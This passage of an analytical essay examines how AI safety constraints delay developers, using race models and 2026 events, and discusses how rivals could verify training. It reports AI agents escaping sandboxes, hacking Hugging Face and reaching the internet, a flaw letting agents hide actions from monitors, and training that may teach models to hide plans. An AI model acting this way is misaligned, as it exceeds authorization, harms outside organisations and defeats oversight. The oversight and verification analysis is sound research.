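A constraint that adds 10% to the computation causes a delay shorter than any of these leads. One that doubles the computation causes a delay long enough to erase all of them at g = 3, and all but the American lead over China at g = 6. For a developer whose budget keeps pace with its rivals', however, doubling the computation causes a delay of about 77 days, which is longer than a lead of seven weeks but shorter than one of 96 days. These are typical leads, and most developers are not in the lead. A company already three months behind would fall a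 few weeks further behind under a 10% constraint.

Waiting periods and slow tests are already measured in time, so they need no conversion into delay. A developer cannot shorten a compulsory wait by spending more money. Anthropic's 14-day wait is equivalent to 4% to 7% more training computation. A 90-day wait, the longest in the range Amodei wants in law, would be equivalent to 31% to 56% more, and would use up a seven-week lead if only the leading company had to wait.

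### Costs that raise the price of running a model

Other constraints make each answer more expensive to produce but don't delay the model's release. In Kokotajlo's terms, the model remains date-competitive but becomes less cost-competitive.

An extra cost each time customers use the model is often easier to bear than a delay, because the developer pays it while the model is bringing in revenue, whereas a delayed model earns nothing until it is ready. The developer can accept a lower profit margin for a while, or use the expensive setting only for tasks where a failure would do serious harm.

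A constraint that requires more computation hurts a company more when chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If a company has no spare chips and needs 25% more computation per answer, it can sell a fifth fewer answers, and each one costs more to produce. But its customers will find it harder to leave if its rivals are also short of capacity.

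A constraint can also cause delay by increasing the computation needed to generate each response, because RL requires a model to generate many responses during training. Suppose generating responses takes four-fifths of the computation in a training run, and a constraint increases the computation per response by 25%. The run then needs 20% more computation, which delays it by 61 days at g = 3 or 37 days at g = 6. The monitorability tax can cause delay in this way when a developer chooses a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI did not report in its comparison how much later such a model would be ready.

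### Abilities that more computation cannot restore

A single index can hide which abilities a constraint has weakened. Ho and colleagues found in a 2025 paper that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall scores predicted. A constraint that weakened only coding might barely change Anthropic's place on the index while damaging the part of its business that depends on coding.

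A delay may also cause further delay once AI systems do much of the research. A developer whose model arrives two months late has to do its research with a weaker model for those two months, so its next model may be even later. The formula includes only the original delay.

The conversion fails if no amount of computation lets the constrained method match the unconstrained one's ability. MONA may be such a case, since an overseer who cannot see why a strategy is good will not approve it however long the training lasts. Developers could test for this by training models with and without the constraint at several sizes. If the constrained method always needs about twice as much computation for the same score, m is 2 and the delay is finite. But suppose the unconstrained method scores 80 with one unit of computation and 90 with ten, while the constrained one scores 80 with two units, 85 with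 twenty, and still 85 with two hundred. The constraint then delays the developer by a few months in reaching 80, but the developer may never reach 90.

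## How developers behave when safety slows them down

A developer that accepts a delay falls behind only if its rivals keep going, so the effect of a constraint depends partly on how rivals respond. Game theorists have modeled races between developers mathematically, and two researchers have paid volunteers to play one as a game. Since July 2026 there has also been a record of what OpenAI and Anthropic did when safety problems interrupted their work.

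### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

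Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level q, the follower can let it win. That is worth q(1 − e) to the follower, because the leader's AI works with probability q. The follower can instead undercut the leader by choosing a safety level just below q − Δ. It then wins, and its own AI works with a probability of almost q − Δ. Undercutting is the better choice if

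$$q - \Delta > q(1-e), \quad \text{which means} \quad q > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants to win with as much safety as it can, so it chooses the highest level at which undercutting doesn't pay:

$$q = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

The lead is measured in the same units as safety, so if complete safety would delay a team by 15 months and the leader is three months ahead, its lead is 0.2. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried for 0.6, the follower could expect a payoff of almost 0.4 from undercutting it on safety and only 0.3 from letting it win. With an enmity of 1 and the same lead, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

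The model assumes that a team without any precautions always causes a disaster, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But the formula shows why knowing a company's lead in months isn't enough to predict how careful it will be. A company that could accept its rival's success can be quite careful with a short lead, while one that sees its rival's success as a catastrophe needs a much longer lead to be equally careful.

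Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can be more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows how capable any team is, and 67% if everybody knows. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. In 2013 they thought real teams were effectively ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare themselves on public benchmarks, which brings them closer to the case where everybody knows.

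In the same model, a leader that commits to more safety can reduce the chance of disaster even if it loses to a less careful rival. If the lead is again 0.2 and the enmity 1, and the leader publicly commits to a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win with a safety level of almost 0.4. That is about twice the level the leader would otherwise have chosen, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 60%. However, the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.2 to 0, so it has no selfish reason to make the commitment. The benefit also depends on the follower using the extra room to be safer instead of to win by more.

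### Races with many rounds

Unlike models of a single race with one prize, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes the money that developers earn along the way and their chance to react to each other. In its model, an unsafe developer moves v times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

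Suppose the final prize is so large that income along the way hardly matters. Winning it at the safe speed is worth 100 per year of racing. If v is 1.5, an unsafe winner finishes in two-thirds of the time, which raises the value to 150 per year. If p is 60%, it keeps the prize only 40% of the time, so it expects 60. Two developers that finish together share the prize. The first developer can then expect:

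| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

Being unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, yet two unsafe developers get 30 each and two safe ones get 50. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but now its existence depends on the risk. Two developers do better by both being safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1. For safety to spread through copying, it has to earn more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires 3v(1 − p) to be less than 1. Safety is therefore better for everyone but loses out when

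$$1-\frac{1}{v} < p < 1-\frac{1}{3v}$$

At a speed advantage of 1.5, this range runs from 33% to 78%. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk even for the group, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules could do harm. Above 78%, the danger to the developer itself is enough to make safety spread without regulation.

The payoffs also imply that near the top of the range, at risks from about 67% to 78%, each developer would choose safety if it could be sure that the other would. At a risk of 70%, for example, an unsafe developer expects 45 against a safe rival, less than the 50 it would get by being safe too. Against an unsafe rival, it expects 22.5, whereas a safe developer would get nothing. A promise that each could check might therefore be enough to make both choose safety. Below 67%, each would still gain by breaking the promise.

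In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying each other's last move. Han and colleagues found that adding this strategy made little difference when the prize was large and close, because a developer that starts safe against an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round. If it then copies the rival, both move at the same speed and it never catches up. When the prize is so distant that yearly income matters more, safe and copying strategies do much better.

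Whether frontier developers are in a short race or a long one depends on what they expect. They already earn large revenues, so they have something to protect. But a company that believes AI will soon improve itself, and that the first to get there will stay ahead, has reason to act as if the race were short. Two companies with identical products could behave quite differently if their leaders disagree about this.

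### The number of companies

Adding teams usually increases the danger in the 2013 model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its money and staff between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

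They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

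An example with invented figures shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Even the winner expects 70 − 90 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while others race expects −90. If it joins, it might have a one in four chance of winning, and its entry might raise the chance of catastrophe to 33%. It then expects about 17 − 99 = −82. The firm therefore does better by joining, although this makes the outcome worse for all the others.

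This may explain why the head of a company can warn of catastrophe, ask for rules that bind everyone, and keep investing billions.

Limits on computing power have mixed effects in this model. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm has enough to pursue both speed and safety. In a market above the critical size, extra resources increase the danger. A government that only restricted chips could therefore increase the danger in a market with two or three developers.

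Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful than most about one firm slowing down first. They argue that rivals should slow down too if they believe the firm's commitment to go slower, and that all of them may end up better off. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, which probably made such commitments harder to believe.

### Volunteers in a race

These models assume that players calculate their interests or copy those who do well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338, who played in pairs. Each player acted as a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

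A safe choice moved the player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Two safe players also earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When one player chose safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

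The winner could then lose everything in a setback. A winner who had always played unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe would each expect about 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

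Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. (One caption in the paper reverses the difference between the lowest risk and the other two, but the summary statistics and regressions both support the direction given here.) The researchers had predicted that players would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. They had also predicted that people's attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose the unsafe option, but the data did not support this either.

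The three risk levels happen to fall below, inside and above the range that produces a dilemma in the 2019 model. Under that model, one would expect mostly safe play at 90% risk, but the players took the unsafe option more than half the time, even though two players who always did so could expect to lose nearly all their earnings. A severe private risk evidently doesn't guarantee caution, at least among people who are new to the game.

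The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players followed their rivals. In one analysis, an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In a second analysis, which accounted for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the effect was smaller. For a player who had just been safe, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds by about a third, and this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

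The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step by which a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafely, those who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to do so again. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they caution against reading the associations as cause and effect.

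A game like this can show that a race leads ordinary people to take risks even if they do not hate their rival or enjoy gambling. But because every player had a rival, the researchers could not tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition. To measure that, they would have needed a group that developed the same technology alone.

The game also can't show how often a company would behave this way. A player risked a few pounds, would never meet the other person, and had no employees, customers or regulators to answer to. These differences might make a company more careful. But a player's risks could hurt only that player, whereas an AI company can harm people outside the race, which gives it less reason to hold back. The players' average age was 28 and 44% of them were South African, so the experiment needs repeating elsewhere even as a study of human behaviour.

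### OpenAI's first pause

Events in 2026 tested how developers behave when real money is at stake. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company responded by immediately ceasing to run its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

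OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its training environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. When it announced the pause, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work with Astra. Fortune reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, so the pause slowed the next generation of models without stopping the business that funds them.

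OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total, but estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

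If generating responses takes four-fifths of the computation in a training run, monitoring every response adds 16% to the run's computation, which is a substantial burden. A developer with a fixed budget would fall behind by about 49 days if the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, or by about 30 days if it falls to a sixth.

The company also changed its training. It now applies its main alignment methods at more stages of RL on its most capable models, uses reward models that better detect unsafe behaviour, and trains more against reward hacking. These measures are training constraints, unlike the stronger isolation of the test environment.

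OpenAI began to release Astra sixteen days after announcing the pause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents a new test, based on the July incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. This was the company's own test of a problem it already knew about, and other problems appeared within weeks.

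### The second pause and a cancelled release

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October, so the 11-day pause would have begun on 20 September.

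During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in the software and mistakes in how the company had set up its services, and used them to escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training, this time without internet access. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

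Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

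In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship, because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. This was 75 days after it had begun to release the original Astra.

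### Anthropic's delay and the companies' standing

Anthropic had also reported incidents in which test versions of its models reached other organisations' systems. In November it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is longer than both of OpenAI's training pauses combined. It also adopted its 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that Anthropic was only days away from selling its shares to the public, so the delay came at a time when a company would normally want to look as strong as possible.

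Neither company appears to have suffered badly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks while generating less text, and the company says the new Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although it had postponed its share listing until the following year. Companies postpone listings for many reasons, so the postponement is weak evidence that the pauses hurt OpenAI. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its delay.

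It is harder to know where the companies would have stood without the pauses. Both were growing quickly, and a company's revenue and valuation can keep rising even when it loses several weeks of progress. The loss would show up later, if at all, when a rival released its model first.

### How well the models fit

The simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma implies that a developer will never accept a safeguard that slows it down if it has to do so alone, but OpenAI accepted several without waiting for an agreement or a law. It was at the frontier when it stopped training its best models twice in one summer and autumn, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes restraint impossible.

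Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model does better because in it a leader can be as cautious as its lead allows. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about a quarter of the 96 days that another company has typically needed to match a leading model. Even the gap between the two Astra releases was shorter than 96 days. A company could therefore have taken these pauses without expecting to lose its place. Neither company has paused for six months, which would be a much harder test.

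The timing fits Han and colleagues' model if a developer learns about the risk over time. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of a ruinous setback at 60% before July and 80% afterwards. These percentages are invented, and only the direction of the change matters. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the expected value of being unsafe against a safe rival falls from 60 to 30, below the 50 from being safe. An incident can therefore make caution the more profitable choice even if the company's goodwill hasn't changed.

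The same reasoning explains why the pauses were short. Once engineers have repaired the known weaknesses, the company's estimate of the risk falls and racing becomes attractive again. The danger is that the estimate falls more than the actual risk does. OpenAI resumed full development after July and had another escape by late September.

Some of the restraint may not have been a sacrifice. A company whose agents break into other organisations' computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and attention from regulators, so it would have reason to stop and repair its systems even if it had no rivals and no interest in long-term safety. OpenAI's pauses show that it will pause work to prevent harm that outsiders can trace back to it. They are much weaker evidence that it would do the same for harms that stay hidden or would appear only in a later, more capable model.

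Anthropic's delay is a better example of restraint before a disaster, and it came after OpenAI had paused. That order would be expected if companies follow their rivals' last move, as the players in the experiment did, or if a sacrifice by one firm makes it easier for others to slow down. But Anthropic had also had incidents of its own, and Amodei gave the speed of recent progress as a reason for slowing, so we can't distinguish between these explanations from a single delay by one rival.

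Developers also seem more willing to accept a temporary delay than a lasting loss of efficiency. A rule about architecture may hold a developer back more with every generation of models, whereas a two-week pause delays it only once. OpenAI was willing to stop training for a time, but apparently not to give up a lasting gain in efficiency. Between its two pauses it released Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth to save computing power and is harder for its monitors to read than the previous model. The main exception is OpenAI's monitoring, which adds a 20% overhead for as long as the company keeps the system running. A better test of the models of competition than either pause would be whether OpenAI still accepts that overhead after a year without a public incident, with a cheaper rival close behind.

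## Whether rivals can check how a model was trained

A developer that slows down for safety wants to know whether its rivals are doing the same. A promise can be enough in some of the races that Han and colleagues modelled, but only if each company can check that the other is keeping it. Companies cannot yet check this for most training constraints.

### Why an update rule is harder to check than a stock of chips

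A limit on computing power applies to hardware, which is hard to hide. Advanced chips come from a few manufacturers, and a data centre full of them needs a large building and a lot of electricity. An inspector can count the chips without learning what they calculate.

A constraint on an update rule may come down to a few lines of code. For example, if graders are not allowed to see the chain of thought, one line of the training program sends them only the prompt and the answer. Changing that line to send the reasoning too would break the rule. Both versions run on the same chips and need almost the same computing power, and an engineer can switch between them in a minute.

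A finished model may not show which training program was used to make it. Training produces a list of numbers that does not include the grader. A model that never writes down a plan to cheat may have no such plans, or training with a grader may have taught it not to write them down.

Rivals could verify more by inspecting each other's code, but that would expose rewards, training tasks and settings, which are among the things they would most like to copy. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. To judge the risk, reviewers often need the information a company most wants to protect. Rivals will therefore rarely inspect each other directly, and any check has to go through someone both sides trust.

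### Re-running part of the training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking training through the chips. (Chinchilla was a Google DeepMind language model.) Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records to show an inspector how a declared training run had produced those weights. A snapshot that no declared run explained would be evidence of a hidden run. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

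*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops the record-keeping part. The developer hands over its data, its code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks whether this produces the second. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers used in training, so it cannot search afterwards for a convenient set. Because models briefly overfit to data they have just been trained on, the verifier can test whether a particular item was in the latest batch.

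Suppose a model rewrites a test with probability 0.50. According to the training record, it did so once, earned a reward of +1, and went through one update with a learning rate of 0.1. A verifier who repeats the update gets a probability of 0.52. If the probability at the next checkpoint is still 0.50, the recorded reward or update rule is false.

RL makes such records harder to check, because the training data include the model's own attempts and their scores. A verifier can repeat the update to confirm that the recorded scores produced the recorded weights, but this doesn't show how the grader arrived at the scores. If the grader gave an attempt 0 because of its reasoning, the developer could record that 0 as a score for the answer, and repeating the update would still produce the recorded weights. To detect this, the verifier would have to run the grader again on the answer alone. A grader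 that is itself a language model may give a different score the second time even if the developer recorded the first one honestly.

The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different types of chip. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) made training runs match exactly across three types of Nvidia chip in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, but their largest model had only 117 million parameters. A verifier who accepts approximate matches could miss small, unrecorded changes to the training.

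*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines methods of this kind into six largely independent layers. Some rely on security features in the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that countries could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheating. No frontier developer is publicly known to have let an outsider re-run part of its main training.

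### Code, staff and finished models

Reading the training code is a simpler method. It shows what each grader should receive and would expose a deliberate, undisguised breach. However, it does not prove that the code the evaluator read is the code that ran. To prove that, the developer would have to store a fingerprint of the code with each checkpoint and let the evaluator repeat some of the training.

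There is also a lot to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

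Staff can tell an evaluator which part of the code matters and why somebody changed it. They can also report a breach that the company would rather hide. But they can only report what they have noticed, and they have to feel safe doing so. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who led the writing of the 2025 position paper on monitorability, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators can't rely on staff who are afraid to report what they know.

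Testing the finished model requires the least cooperation. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability tests, along with code to run them. Anyone who can read a model's raw reasoning can run the tests. They measure how monitorable the model is, but don't show why. A low score might come from graders that punished honest reasoning, from a larger network that needs fewer words, or from a new architecture. These causes are hard to separate, as the uncertainty over GPT-6 Astra's decline shows. A high score doesn't rule out a breach, which may be too slight to affect the result.

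### Why architecture is easier to check than reward

A company that lied about its model's architecture would need more people to keep the secret, for longer, than one that lied about the reward used in training. A model cannot run without its architecture, so the engineers who train it and those who deliver it to customers all have to know much of the design, which normally stays the same throughout a training run. The reward may come from many graders that engineers adjust during training, and the finished model runs without them.

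Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculation that passes through nothing readable, gives evaluators a number to check. But its value depends on what counts as readable. In November 2026 Redwood Research published a version that settles this from the way a model is built. A point where text comes out counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce text, code or other human material there by imitating such material.
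- The developer has not added new symbols or lists of numbers to what can come out.
- The developer has not altered the model to treat the text as some other kind of data.

Coconut fails the second condition, for example, because it passes on hidden states where words would otherwise come out.

An evaluator can answer all three from the architecture, the training plan and the way the developer intends to run the model. The depth is therefore known before training begins, when changing the design costs least. For an ordinary Transformer it is roughly

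$$L \, (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

where L is the number of layers, d the number of values in each internal state, S the number of tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 8,192 values and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all the layers twice for each token would double it to 10,320. A latent chain of thought of 1,000 steps would raise it to about 5.2 million. Redwood Research found no open-weight model reasoning in text with a depth above 17,000, so a limit of 20,000 would allow every current model of that kind and rule out the latent one by a wide margin.

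A limit would be less useful against looping, because a developer could replace 120 layers with 60 that run twice, which leaves the depth about the same, and then add loops later. Redwood Research thinks the definition of depth gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro too high a figure, because it counts long chains of calculation that involve very little computing. The definition could also miss some dangers, since a shallow model trained on a deep one's outputs might inherit them without becoming any deeper.

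The measure can be determined early only because it doesn't depend on most of what happens in training. A developer could penalize bad thoughts until the reasoning became useless to a monitor, without changing the depth. The measure can support a rule about architecture, but an evaluator can't use it to learn anything about the rewards.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026) had already suggested how companies might report such figures. Each company would regularly publish the rough distribution of depths across its near-frontier models, and an outside evaluator would verify it. The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. If the reports left out prototypes, rivals would learn about a new architecture only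 when it reached the market.

Evaluators would not have to see the architecture, since interviews with employees and a way for them to blow the whistle to the evaluator could be enough. The company could express each model's depth as a multiple of some open-weight model's, which would reveal little about the design. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has in effect done this already by stating that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Redwood Research points out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. A verified report comparing Astra's depth with theirs would settle the question.

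Companies would also share their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish what they found, perhaps every six months. Each company would also publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning, explaining how it weighs performance against monitorability and roughly how much of its research goes into such designs. Of the three, only sharing evidence could reveal much about rewards.

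### What the companies disclose

The November 2026 version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* examines what three companies already report. It scores 21 possible disclosures, partly on whether an outsider could verify them, and selects five. The earlier version treated outside access as a separate requirement alongside four indicators.

| Indicator | What it would show | Practice by October 2026 |
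|---|---|---|
| **Outside access to raw reasoning and architecture** | Whether the model still needs written reasoning | Some companies shared raw reasoning with METR in a pilot. Google DeepMind may grant access for a specific purpose. |
| **Naturalness** | Whether people can follow the reasoning | All three companies report evidence, but only Google DeepMind uses a score like the recommended one. |
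| **Faithfulness** | Whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Anthropic and OpenAI report different tests. Google DeepMind does not report any systematically. |
| **Detection** | How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | All three report results from different tests. |
| **Uplift** | How much reading the reasoning adds to watching actions | All three report results from different tests. |

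For each indicator, at least one company has reported figures, but most come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat. The Frontier Model Forum called for standardized evaluations in January, but by the autumn the companies still measured the same properties in different ways, so a rival could not tell whether another company's model was losing readability faster than its own.

The indicators mainly describe the finished model. The one that comes closest to checking the training recommends reporting faithfulness before and after post-training, the stage that includes RL. If the score fell between the two measurements, something in post-training probably caused the drop, and an evaluator would know to examine that stage. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also concedes that disclosure may not be enough to protect monitorability. OpenAI published the evidence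 of Astra's decline and released the model despite considerable criticism.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extended the idea to the period before deployment. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

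The guidelines would give an evaluator specific practices to check. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should review training data for tasks that reward cheating, keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, and set thresholds for blocking a model that recognizes when someone is testing it. They should also keep transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage, so that nobody can edit them later. This would prevent tampering with stored transcripts, but it wouldn't correct any that were false or incomplete when the company stored them.

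OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither is independent enough to reassure a competitor. Rivals would trust a safety case more if outsiders could check it against the records it is based on.

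### Embedded evaluators

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give outside evaluators the access employees have. OpenAI had already tried a limited version of this. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose any removals.

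Anthropic went much further in October and gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

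Anthropic's main technical exclusion is model architecture, which should be the easiest thing to verify. Reuters reports that METR is not allowed to see the architecture, while UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, lists it among the grounds for removing details from publications. The difference matters because evaluators who have seen the architecture can at least confirm a depth figure without publishing the design. If METR cannot see it, METR would have to rely on interviews, as Redwood Research suggests.

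OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's six-person team will see selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes to training, and will publish a report on training incentives. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses after training, and Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as also offering source code, depending on what each evaluation needs.

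These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

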